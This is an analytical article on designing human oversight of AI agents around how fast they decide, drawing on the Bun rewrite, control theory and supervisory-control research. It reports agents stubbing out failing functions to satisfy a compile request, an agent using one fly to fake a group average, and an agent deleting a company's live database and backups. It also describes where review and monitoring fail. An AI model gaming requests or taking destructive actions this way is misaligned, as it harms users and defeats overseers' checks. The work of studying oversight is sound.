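# Matching human oversight to the timescales of an AI agent's decisions

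## Why speed limits what people can review

Human oversight of an AI agent means supervising it so that someone can catch and correct its failures. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting on its own through tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. The supervisor is the person responsible for one or more agents. Agents act in seconds, while supervisors need minutes or hours to understand what they are looking at. Whoever designs the oversight therefore has to work out which decisions a person can review in time, and what should govern the rest. Engineers faced versions of this problem in power plants and aircraft decades before language models existed, and much of what they learned applies to AI agents.

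### One rewrite at two speeds

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner, who works for Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to translate Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner wanted it in Rust because that language rules out many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 64 copies of Claude working at once. In the busiest hour they made 695 commits (saved sets of changes), roughly one every five seconds, and added about 44,000 lines.

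Before any of that, Sumner had spent about three hours talking with Claude about how patterns in the Zig code should map onto Rust. Claude wrote up the result as a porting guide. Other agents drew up a table of how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory, and Sumner read over the material. He tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448.

A person could usefully check the guide. It was short enough to read, it existed before any code depended on it, and a mistake in it would have spread through the whole program. The guide is a slow choice, which is a decision, such as a plan or a design, that shapes many later actions. The commits are fast actions, decisions that an agent carries out too quickly for a person to judge as they happen.

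An agent can quickly make a choice with lasting effects, such as how to interpret a goal. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, Claude took this as permission to replace the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. This would have satisfied the request but left those functions doing nothing, and correcting it took a changed instruction and a few hours. Small, fast actions can also cause harm. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, since fixed. In one, a placeholder number left in the code cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached that limit.

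### How an agent alternates between choosing and acting

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program on the user's machine combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is one action taken through a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. The program carries out any tool call, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. The user regains control only when the model returns a final message. One turn, from the user's request to that message, can contain hundreds of tool calls.

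A plan is the agent's list of steps for reaching its goal. Codex has a dedicated tool for updating the plan, which the model calls just as it calls the tool that runs commands. So a decision that will determine the next three hours of work can appear in the log as a single entry between two commands that list a folder's contents. A supervisor who sorts decisions by how long the agent spent on them will miss it.

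In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh distinguish giving a tool a task, which delegates action, from giving an agent a goal, which also delegates discretion over how to pursue it. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did. Failures can occur when the agent turns the goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions.

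An agent's choices also need to stay consistent over time, and sometimes they don't. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. One had watched an agent settle an important technical question in one part of a project, forget it hours later and settle it differently elsewhere. Each part may look reasonable to someone who reviews it alone, because the fault is the inconsistency between them.

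### Forms of oversight

Engineers use the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a person sets goals and steps in from time to time while a machine handles the details. The agent loop closely fits the stricter definition in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. Under that definition, one or more operators set the initial conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by sensing its surroundings and acting on them without waiting for the operator.

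Within supervisory control a person can step in at different moments. Four forms of oversight cover most of the possibilities.

| Form | What the supervisor does | If the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Approves or refuses an action before the agent takes it | The agent waits |
| Veto window | Cancels an announced action within a fixed period | The action goes ahead when the period ends |
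| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | Watches the agent at work, and stops or redirects it | The agent carries on |
| Review afterwards | Examines finished work and has it corrected or undone | The result stands |

The last column matters most when the supervisor is slow. Only a hold gives protection when the supervisor is asleep, in a meeting or busy with another agent, because it makes the work wait. To avoid stopping all the work, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, proposes that the software trace which planned actions depend on the held one and let the agent continue with the others. Holds also demand attention, and people who face a stream of approval requests come to approve by reflex, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists among the causes of "oversight saturation".

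Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is probably the most common form of oversight because it least requires the supervisor to react quickly. It works only where someone can still correct the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, some of them irreversible, and that people must therefore also supervise while the agent runs. Few people seem to do this. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were heavy users who knew that agents make mistakes, yet they rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They split the work into small tasks, let the agent finish each one and read the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the habit may be less widespread than the interviews suggest.

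A standing rule is a limit that someone sets in advance and software enforces automatically on every action, so unlike all four forms, it needs no person at the moment of action. About two minutes into the full run of the Bun rewrite, the copies of Claude began to disrupt one another's unsaved work with commands that set aside or discard changes. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands, and the work continued. This was not yet a standing rule, because it depended on the model's compliance. Later, when Bun's own tests threatened to overwhelm the machine, he decided the job "needed stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system cap memory and processor use. That cap was a standing rule, but it didn't cover disk space, and the machine still ran out of space and crashed several times.

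### What makes a review meaningful

A person can click "approve" without reviewing anything. Meaningful review requires someone with enough information, time and authority to change the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives nearly the same conditions and adds that without them, approval becomes largely a formality.

In this definition, whether there is enough time for review depends on the review window and the response time. The review window runs from the moment the supervisor can see a decision until its harm becomes impossible or impractical to undo. The response time is how long the supervisor needs to notice the decision, understand it, decide what to do and make a stop take effect. If the response time is longer than the window, the review cannot change the outcome, however able the reviewer. Some actions leave almost no window. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points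 out that emergency stops and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible.

Information is harder to measure, but Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork, divides effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and some control, but neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh suggest one reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

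At one field site, a computational biology laboratory, researchers test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. They run the agents under fixed conditions and examine the outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching live. In one task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved in periods of light and dark. The accepted method is to compute averages for every fly and then average across the group. The agent's figures fell within the permitted error, and the researchers at first counted the run a success. When they later reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. They judged the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

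The fly data in that laboratory could wait for weeks, so reviewers had plenty of time, but checking only the output would still have missed the error. Meaningful review takes time, but time alone doesn't give reviewers the evidence they need, and neither does a complete record. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents answered a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to reach a short answer. Reading the messages would take about half an hour.

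In a more hopeful example from another task at the same laboratory, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first checked a plot of the left and right leg tips over a couple of seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, an expert can see at a glance that an earlier step has gone wrong. But the plot still looks plausible if every label is shifted by one video frame, which can happen when an agent carelessly passes data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. A well-chosen cue shortens the response time only for the errors it reveals, which is a reason to choose cues with particular failures in mind.

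### Where the question comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in a December 1959 lecture that people may act too slowly to control their machines. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener was responding to the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He granted that we may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but this doesn't mean we can understand it in less time than the machine takes to do it, and criticism that arrives after the event is no use. Because human action is slow, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall.

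Wiener's second point is that human action depends on feedback, so the power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who does not know that it needs stopping. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they no longer sense their body's position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The harm built up because the bad news reached the owner too slowly, not because the factory ran too fast for him to react. Wiener concluded that where we cannot interfere once a machine has started, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we want.

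*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) applies much the same reasoning to the companies that build the most advanced models. Even when an automated monitor correctly flags an agent's misbehaviour, the agent can keep working until an employee reviews the flag and pauses it. A delay of a couple of hours could have severe consequences. The paper treats this delay as a temporary, unintended handover of control.

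Wiener left open what the slow human should do instead of checking everything. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) took up the question for operators of industrial plants. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. If designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer will make them faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at "some meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge doubted that the operator could do even this and called the task impossible, since a human whose judgement was not good enough for the job has no clear grounds for overruling the computer.

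Bainbridge's argument assumes that the machine is both faster and better than its operator, but an AI agent can be faster than its supervisor without being better. A good programmer can often tell in ten minutes whether a translated function matches the original, but he can't spend ten minutes on each of 695 commits made in an hour. In another respect, the agent's supervisor is worse off than Bainbridge's operator, because nobody has fully specified the agent's decisions and there is no complete set of rules to check them against.

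Judgement at a higher level was workable for Bun because there was a standard that did not come from the agent. The program already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that the translation did not touch. Sumner also had separate copies of Claude look for faults in each change. Before accepting the result, he confirmed that the tests were running, checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and read a good deal of the code side by side with the original. The 19 faults still got through. Much of the work that people give to agents has no such test suite, and Bainbridge's objection still largely applies to it.

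Bainbridge's design advice also still serves as a rough guide. If a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, a manual shutdown will do. If it can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

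### The order of work

To apply that advice to a particular agent, the designer first needs to know when a slow supervisor can steer a fast system at all, which is a question for control theory. The designer also needs a list of the agent's decisions sorted by speed and consequence, which the log does not provide. The designer can then compare the time available to review each kind of decision with the time a person would realistically take to respond. Decisions that nobody can review in time need standing rules. For the others, the designer decides what a supervisor should watch while the agent runs and which plans, commitments and finished work deserve a careful reading. Harm that builds up through steps that each look harmless, as in the bottle factory, needs a separate check. Finally, the designer should test the whole arrangement with real people, and repeat the test as the agents get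 faster and the supervisors, perhaps, get out of practice.

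## When a slow supervisor can steer a fast system

A person running an electric motor sets a voltage and watches the speed. The current in the windings changes much faster than the speed, but the person can ignore it because it settles by itself soon after each change of voltage. According to control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by measuring and correcting them, this kind of arrangement works when the fast part settles without help and errors in the slow quantities grow slowly compared with the supervisor's response time. Both conditions have exact forms for motors and chemical plants but apply to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy still gives a designer three useful tests.

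### The two-timescale model

The standard model consists of two equations:

x′ = f(x, z, u)

εz′ = g(x, z, u)

Here x stands for the slow quantities, such as the motor's speed, and z for the fast ones, such as its current. The supervisor chooses the input u. A prime marks a rate of change over time, and f and g describe how those rates depend on the present state and the input. The small positive number ε (epsilon) sets how much faster z can change than x. Since z′ equals g divided by ε, z changes very quickly unless g is close to zero. If the slow quantities take about an hour to change and time is measured in hours, ε is roughly the fast part's response time in hours.

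Kokotovic (1983), in *Applications of Singular Perturbation Techniques to Control Problems*, writes the motor in this form, with the inductance L, which is small in most motors, as ε:

x′ = az

Lz′ = bx − Rz + u

R is the electrical resistance, and a and b are constants of the motor.

Setting ε to zero gives the slow model. The second equation becomes 0 = g(x, z, u), which has no derivative and can be solved for z. The solution is z = h(x, u), which for the motor is z = (u + bx)/R. Substituting it into the first equation gives x′ = f(x, h(x, u), u), or x′ = (a/R)(bx + u) for the motor. The current no longer appears, so someone choosing the voltage can work with the speed alone.

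The fast model instead uses a stretched time scale, τ = t/ε. If ε is 0.01 hours, one unit of τ lasts 36 seconds. Over a few such units x barely changes, so we can treat it as constant and get dz/dτ = g(x, z, u). This equation describes what the fast part does just after a disturbance or a new instruction. The slow model treats that period as instantaneous, which is harmless if z converges to h(x, u) but disastrous if z diverges.

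### Tikhonov's theorem

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov worked out around 1950 when the slow model is trustworthy. In Kokotovic's version, the functions must be smooth and three further conditions must hold:

- The solution z = h(x, u) stands apart from any other solutions of 0 = g(x, z, u).
- With x frozen, the fast part settles to h(x, u) by itself from wherever it starts.
- It goes on being pulled back all along the slow path, so that small deviations always die out at some minimum rate. In symbols, the eigenvalues of ∂g/∂z have real parts below a fixed negative number.

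Then, over a fixed period and for small enough ε,

x(t) = x̄(t) + O(ε)

z(t) = h(x̄(t), u(t)) + O(ε), after a brief initial period,

where x̄ is the solution of the slow model and O(ε) means an error no larger than some constant times ε. The smaller ε is, the shorter the initial period.

The theorem needs one more condition to cover unlimited time. *Stabilization of Nonaffine Nonlinear Systems Using Time-Scale Separation* (Hovakimyan, Lavretsky and Sasane, 2005) uses a version from a standard textbook, in which the slow model must itself return to its target at an exponential rate. Otherwise, small errors could accumulate. *Singular Perturbations and Order Reduction in Control Theory* (Kokotovic, O'Malley and Sannuti, 1975) gives a simpler rule for linear systems: if the slow and fast models are both stable, the whole system is stable for every ε below some threshold.

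A wider gap in speeds also lets a system recover from larger disturbances. Kokotovic analyses the pair x′ = x − x³ + z and εz′ = −x − z, where a smaller ε makes z change faster relative to x. With ε below 0.01, he guarantees recovery from any starting point with x between −1 and 1 and z between −10 and 10. With ε below 0.005, the guaranteed range for z doubles.

The most important requirement in practice is that the fast part settle by itself, but much can also depend on where it settles, as another of Kokotovic's examples shows. He takes εz′ = −(z + xt)(z − 2)(z − 4), which has three resting values, and lets x change at the rate x²t/z. The value z = 2 is unstable. If z starts slightly below 2, it moves to −xt, and x then decays toward zero. If it starts slightly above 2, it moves to 4, and x grows without limit as t approaches 2√2, about 2.8. The theorem holds in both cases until shortly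 before that time. It guarantees that the slow model is accurate, but an accurate model may still predict a terrible outcome. Similarly, when Sumner asked for all of Bun to compile, Claude settled quickly and steadily on the wrong reading of the request and filled in empty functions.

### A worker that follows a setpoint

A small example shows how large the gap needs to be. Let z be the rate at which a worker changes something, and let v be the setpoint, the rate that the supervisor asks for:

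εz′ = −(z − v)

The remaining error in the project is x, and it changes at the rate x′ = z, where z is the worker's actual correction. The supervisor asks for a correction proportional to the error, v = −kx, where k sets how large a correction the supervisor requests for a given error. The worker closes the difference between z and v in a time of about ε.

In the slow model z equals v, so x′ = −kx. With k = 1 per hour, the error shrinks to 37% of its size in an hour and never changes sign. In the full system, solutions are combinations of terms of the form e^(λt), where λ satisfies ελ² + λ + k = 0. The roots are

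λ = (−1 ± √(1 − 4εk)) / 2ε

A negative root means decay, and a pair of complex roots means oscillation. For k = 1 per hour, the slow model predicts a root of −1.

| Worker's response time ε | Roots, per hour | How good the slow model is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 hours (36 seconds) | −1.01 and −99 | Right to about 1% |
| 0.1 hours (6 minutes) | −1.13 and −8.87 | True rate 13% higher |
| 0.2 hours (12 minutes) | −1.38 and −3.62 | True rate 38% higher |
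| 1 hour | −0.5 ± 0.87i | Misleading: the system oscillates |

The error oscillates when 4εk exceeds 1, which happens here if the worker takes more than 15 minutes to respond. If the worker starts from rest and takes an hour to respond, the error passes through zero and reaches 16% of its original size on the other side after about 3.6 hours. The slow model predicts that 3% of the error would remain at that point, still on the original side. The error overshoots because the supervisor keeps issuing corrections while the worker is still carrying out earlier ones.

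Whether the system oscillates depends only on the product εk, so a supervisor can also steer a slow worker by pushing more gently. A faster worker only makes steering easier. An agent that acts hundreds of times faster than its supervisor is therefore not a problem in itself, provided that it settles.

If one sign changes, so that the worker moves away from the setpoint, its equation becomes εz′ = z − v. Setting ε to zero still gives z = v and x′ = −kx, so the system still looks stable in the slow model. But the full system's characteristic equation is now ελ² − λ − k = 0, whose roots have a positive sum, 1/ε. At least one root therefore has a positive real part whatever k is, and the system is unstable. With ε = 0.01 hours, a deviation nearly triples every 36 seconds.

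No supervisor who sees only x can fix this by choosing a better k. A controller that also read z could restore the stable equation by setting v = 2z + kx, but it would have to be automatic to react within seconds. This gives a mathematical reason for Bainbridge's advice that a process which can fail within seconds needs an automatic response.

### The limit set by delay

So far the error in x has stayed put until someone corrected it. Many errors grow if left alone, as when later work builds on a mistake. The simplest model is

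x′ = ax + u

with a above zero, so that an uncorrected error doubles every 0.69/a units of time. Suppose the supervisor corrects in proportion to the error, but each correction takes effect a time T after the observation behind it. Then u(t) = −Kx(t − T). Without delay, any K above a brings the error down. With delay, Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove that no choice of K works once T reaches 1/a. Stability therefore requires aT to be below 1.

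An error that doubles every 10 seconds grows at a rate of a = 0.069 per second, so the supervisor can control it only if the response time T is under about 14 seconds. A supervisor with a response time of 10 minutes can control only errors that take more than about seven minutes to double.

Even that is optimistic, because the largest allowable delay depends on K. Kunisch and Rodrigues give it as

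T < arccos(a/K) / √(K² − a²)

For an error that doubles every 10 seconds, the longest delay at which the supervisor can still correct it approaches 14 seconds only when the correction strength K is barely larger than the error's growth rate a, and the error then takes very long to disappear. The limit falls to 8.7 seconds when K is twice a, and to 4 seconds when K is five times a. Stronger corrections lower the limit because they overshoot when they are based on an old observation.

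More sophisticated controllers can tolerate longer delays. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) reviews an earlier result about a single fixed linear controller that must handle every delay from zero up to some maximum. For a system with one growing error, that maximum cannot exceed 2/a, or about 29 seconds in the example, but suitable controllers can come arbitrarily close to it.

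A predictive controller also uses a model of the system to forecast x at the moment when its next correction will land, and responds to that forecast. It multiplies the latest observation by e^(aT) to allow for growth during the delay, then adds the effect of the corrections already on their way. If the model, the observation and the delay are all exact, this works for any T. People do something similar when they read a log that is 20 minutes old and guess what the agent is doing now.

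The factor e^(aT) also multiplies mistakes in the observation. With a doubling time of 10 seconds and a delay of one minute, a small error in the observation becomes 64 times larger in the forecast. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) prove for a linear model that the worst-case amplification of measurement noise is at least e^(aT) for any controller.

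Predictors are also sensitive to errors in the model and the delay. *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019) notes that most published designs assume the delay is known perfectly, which is never true of a human supervisor. In the example analysed in *Robust Predictor Feedback for Discrete-Time Systems with Input Delays* (2012), the tolerable model error shrinks rapidly as the delay grows. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the control problem itself, so giving up prediction would not help.

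In his lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), Åström proposes keeping aT below 0.33. For the 10-second error, this allows a delay of less than 5 seconds, a third of the theoretical limit for proportional feedback. He applies the rule to balancing a stick upright on the hand. Short sticks fall faster, so they need quicker reactions. With a neural lag of 0.07 seconds, a person can comfortably balance a stick longer than about half a metre, while a camera system with a lag of 0.02 seconds could manage 4 centimetres. But Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay, for which Åström's rule would require a stick of more than eight metres. People balance much shorter sticks, so the rule describes a comfortable margin and is a poor guide to where control begins to fail.

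Leong and Doyle also find that it matters where the person looks. A lean is easy to see near the top of the stick. Lower down, the hand's movement can cancel the stick's, so a falling stick briefly looks still. By their formula, watching a point a third of the way up a light stick multiplies the minimum noise amplification by almost six. For a stick a metre and a half long, that is as bad as adding more than half a second of delay. A supervisor who watches the wrong indicator can similarly do worse than one who reacts slowly.

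### Nested loops and separable parts

Engineers often create a gap in speeds on purpose through cascade control, which nests a fast control loop inside a slower one. The inner loop keeps a quantity such as flow or current at its setpoint, and the outer loop adjusts the setpoint. According to *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024), the inner loop should be at least five times faster than the outer one. The 12-minute worker in the table above has a ratio of five. The system doesn't oscillate at that ratio, but the slow model's figures are already rough. When one outer loop coordinates several subsystems, the paper bases the outer loop's speed on the slowest one. By the same reasoning, someone who directs a group of agents through a shared plan should wait for the slowest agent to catch up before revising the plan again.

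*From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes a three-layer design for AI agents that run mobile phone networks. A controller makes the real-time decisions, within time limits that range from under a millisecond for adjusting a radio link to hours for reshaping a cell's coverage. An optimizer changes the controller's policy more slowly, and an interpreter supervises at the slowest pace, checking whether the operator's goals are feasible and refining them. Because the controller makes every urgent decision, the interpreter can work slowly without delaying the network.

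A gap in speeds makes a system stable only if its fast and slow parts are each stable, and a system can be stable without one. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) removes the need for a gap by adding a term to the fast part based on how its resting point is about to move. In the setpoint example, adding −kz to the equation for z′ makes the roots exactly −k and −1/ε, so even the worker who takes an hour to respond no longer oscillates. The method needs a formula for the resting point h, which a designer has for a cascade of controllers but not for an AI agent.

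Another question is how little a supervisor needs to know about the fast part. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems they called nearly decomposable, whose parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. They showed that such a system behaves like independent groups in the short run and like a much smaller system, with one variable for each group, in the long run.

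Simon later illustrated this with heat flowing through an insulated building, an example outlined in Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*. Cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between well-insulated rooms last much longer. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest, unless someone leaves the doors open. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) made this precise for systems with random behaviour, deriving the accuracy of the approximation from the strongest coupling between groups and from the groups' internal structure.

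The same two cases occur in software projects. If modules affect one another only through stable interfaces, a supervisor can follow each module through a short status report. The agent that contradicted its earlier technical decision was working on strongly linked modules, so a separate report on each module would not have been enough.

### Three tests for an agent

These results imply that the interval between a supervisor's corrections should be long compared with the time the agent needs to settle after an instruction, but short compared with the time in which the remaining errors grow. A designer can turn these two limits into three tests.

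The first is whether there is a gap between the agent's speed and the supervisor's. In the model, ε is the time the fast part needs to settle at a new setpoint, so tool calls per minute can be a poor measure of the agent's speed. During the Bun rewrite, commits arrived every few seconds, but correcting the empty functions took hours. Like the supervisor of the one-hour worker, a supervisor who revised the instructions every half hour would have been reacting to a state that the previous instruction was still changing.

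Frequent changes of direction can do damage even when each direction is sound. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse AI agents that adjust or switch the controllers of physical systems such as vehicles. In one simulation they alternate between two controllers, each stable when left alone. Their theory guarantees stability if switches are on average more than 1.30 seconds apart, and in the simulation the system in fact became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. In general, they require an average interval of more than

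ln ν / (γ − βT)

where ν measures how far one switch can set the system back, γ is the rate at which it settles between switches, T is the total delay, and β measures how much harm delay does. As the delay grows, the required interval lengthens, and once βT reaches γ the theory no longer guarantees stability at any rate of switching. Time that an agent spends reasoning or waiting for a tool counts towards T.

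The gap that matters for this test concerns how quickly the agent responds to direction. The list of decisions has to record separately how long each decision's effects last compared with how long the agent took to make it.

The second test is whether the fast layer stays within bounds between reviews. A designer can check this on disposable work by leaving the agent alone for as long as a supervisor would, introducing a disturbance such as a missing file or a failing test, and seeing whether the agent recovers. The Bun rewrite initially failed a test of this kind because the copies of Claude disrupted one another's work within minutes, long before an hourly review would have caught it. As with the unstable worker, the fix was to change how the fast layer behaved, and more frequent reviews would have been a poor substitute.

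Staying within bounds is a weaker requirement than Tikhonov's, since a bounded system can oscillate for ever without settling. Saksena, O'Reilly and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Time-Scale Methods in Control Theory*, discuss machines with lightly damped vibrations, for which the usual approximation holds only for a limited time. Under extra assumptions, the slow model still describes their average behaviour. An agent that alternates between two harmless fixes may average out in the same way, but not if it emails a customer each time it switches. A test for staying within bounds also doesn't catch an agent that drifts a little between reviews and looks acceptable at each one.

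The third test is whether a summary captures the agent's effect on the slow quantities. In the model, the supervisor can ignore the details of z because h(x, u) contains everything about them that affects x. For an agent, the summary might be test results, money spent or a list of changed files. One check is whether runs with the same summary leave the project in equally good condition. The fruit-fly analysis fails this check because the sound and unsound methods would both have produced acceptable figures, but only the sound one would be reliable on new data. Bun's test suite was a much better summary, but still imperfect.

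A motor's current can't influence the ammeter that measures it, but an agent often writes the report its supervisor reads. Evidence from outside the agent, like Bun's existing tests, is therefore more reliable than the agent's own account of its work.

### How far the analogy holds

All of this applies to AI agents only by analogy. Agents act in discrete steps, have no known ε, and come with no proof of stability. The theorem assumes smooth functions, but changing one word of an instruction can make an agent act entirely differently. Even with ordinary machines, Saksena and colleagues call sorting slow states from fast ones "a nontrivial modeling task", and they report that attempts to fit discrete-time systems into the strict two-timescale form ran into stability difficulties.

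Recent research narrows the gap only a little. *Time Scale Separation and Hierarchical Control with the Koopman Operator* (2025) learns separate slow and fast models from data, which could help when nobody can write down the system's equations. It still needs measurable variables, and it isn't clear that the state of a codebase is one. Eslami and Yu come closer to real agents by treating adaptation, delay, switching and changes of goal as all reducing a single stability margin, so an agent that adapts quickly can tolerate less delay. But they acknowledge that the bounds may be hard to verify for large language models, and their analysis leaves out misunderstood language. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviews three lines of control-theoretic research on language-model agents and finds that all of them deal with single-agent loops and none explains what happens when several controlled agents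 interact. That research therefore doesn't cover the 64 copies of Claude that worked on Bun.

The guarantee of stability therefore does not carry over to human oversight of an AI agent. An agent that passes all three tests may still go wrong, and one that fails the test for a gap in speeds may be manageable by other means, as *Sensitivity-conditioning* shows for machines. The list of ways to fail carries over better, because a designer can look for each one by experiment without knowing any equations.

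The delay limit also applies in discrete steps. Suppose an error grows by a factor r with every tool call, and each correction subtracts K times the error from d calls earlier. Such proportional corrections can stabilize the error only if r is below 1 + 1/d. For d = 1, stability requires both roots of λ² − rλ + K = 0 to be smaller than 1 in size. This happens only if K is below 1 and r is below 1 + K, so the error must less than double with each call. One turn of a coding agent can contain hundreds of calls, and a supervisor whose corrections always lag 200 calls behind can stabilize only errors that grow by less than half a percent per call.

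Real mistakes rarely grow at a steady rate, so such figures give only a sense of scale. When an agent deletes a database or sends a confidential file, the harm is complete at once, so there is no growth rate to compare with the response time. In these cases, the review window matters instead, including any time before the action when the supervisor can tell that the agent is about to act.

An agent's supervisor is better placed than these models suggest, because a supervisor can often make the agent wait, while nobody can pause a falling stick to decide which way to move. During the wait, the error usually stops growing, however long the decision takes. A hold therefore removes the delay limit for the decisions it covers, but it adds idle time. Whether a decision is worth holding depends on what the agent is deciding and how long the consequences last.

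## Listing the agent's decisions by speed and consequence

A designer can start with an inventory, a table with one row for each kind of decision the agent can make. Each row needs five entries:

- how long the agent takes to decide
- how often it makes decisions of this kind
- how long the effects last
- when the decision becomes hard to undo
- what later work depends on it

The first two entries come from logs of trial runs. Someone who knows the business has to supply the other three, because a command that deletes customer records can look much like one that deletes temporary files.

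### Deciding time and consequence time

Deciding time is how long the agent takes to make a choice, and consequence time is how long that choice affects people or later work. A language model can delete a database in one second, or choose in twenty seconds a program architecture that a company may use for years.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request to the company's cloud provider removed both the data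 and the backups.

Other choices do no harm at first but become harder to undo as the agent builds on them. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks an architectural dependency, a component that the rest of the software will rely on, and immediately writes the code and tests around it. By the time a developer looks at the result, changing the component may require substantial rework. If the agent writes six files an hour that use the component, a developer who objects after ten minutes has one file to redo, while one who objects after eight hours has 48.

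How long a decision took used to be a better guide to its importance than it is now. Reichel and colleagues reviewed 20 sources on slowing down software development and found that all but those about AI coding assume developers write the code themselves. When they do, the time spent writing is also time to reflect. A team that took two weeks to build on a new library had two weeks to notice that the library was poor. An agent can do the same work in an afternoon, but a person still needs as long to reflect as before.

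### Plans, subtasks and tool calls

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards, has a formal language for decisions of different lengths. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a course of action an option and define it by three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π, the policy, gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
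- β, the termination condition, gives the probability that the option ends on reaching each state.

Opening a door is an example of an option. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. If β, the chance of ending, is the same after every step, the option lasts 1/β steps on average, so a 1% chance gives an average of 100 steps. An option can also time out, in which case β depends on how long the option has been running as well as on the current state.

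A single action is an option that always ends after one step. Options can also nest, with one option selecting others. Sutton and colleagues describe a traveller who decides whether to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then how to get a taxi, down to the muscle contractions that lift the telephone to call one.

An AI agent's work nests in the same way. For example, a coding agent might maintain an online bicycle parts shop whose owner has asked it to add gift cards.

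| Level | May start when | What it does | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: add gift cards | The owner has asked for them and the existing tests pass | Selects subtasks | A card works on the test site, or three hours have passed |
| Subtask: store card balances | The test database is running | Selects tool calls | The balance tests pass, or five attempts have failed |
| Tool call: install a library for handling money | The agent has network access | Runs one command | The command returns |

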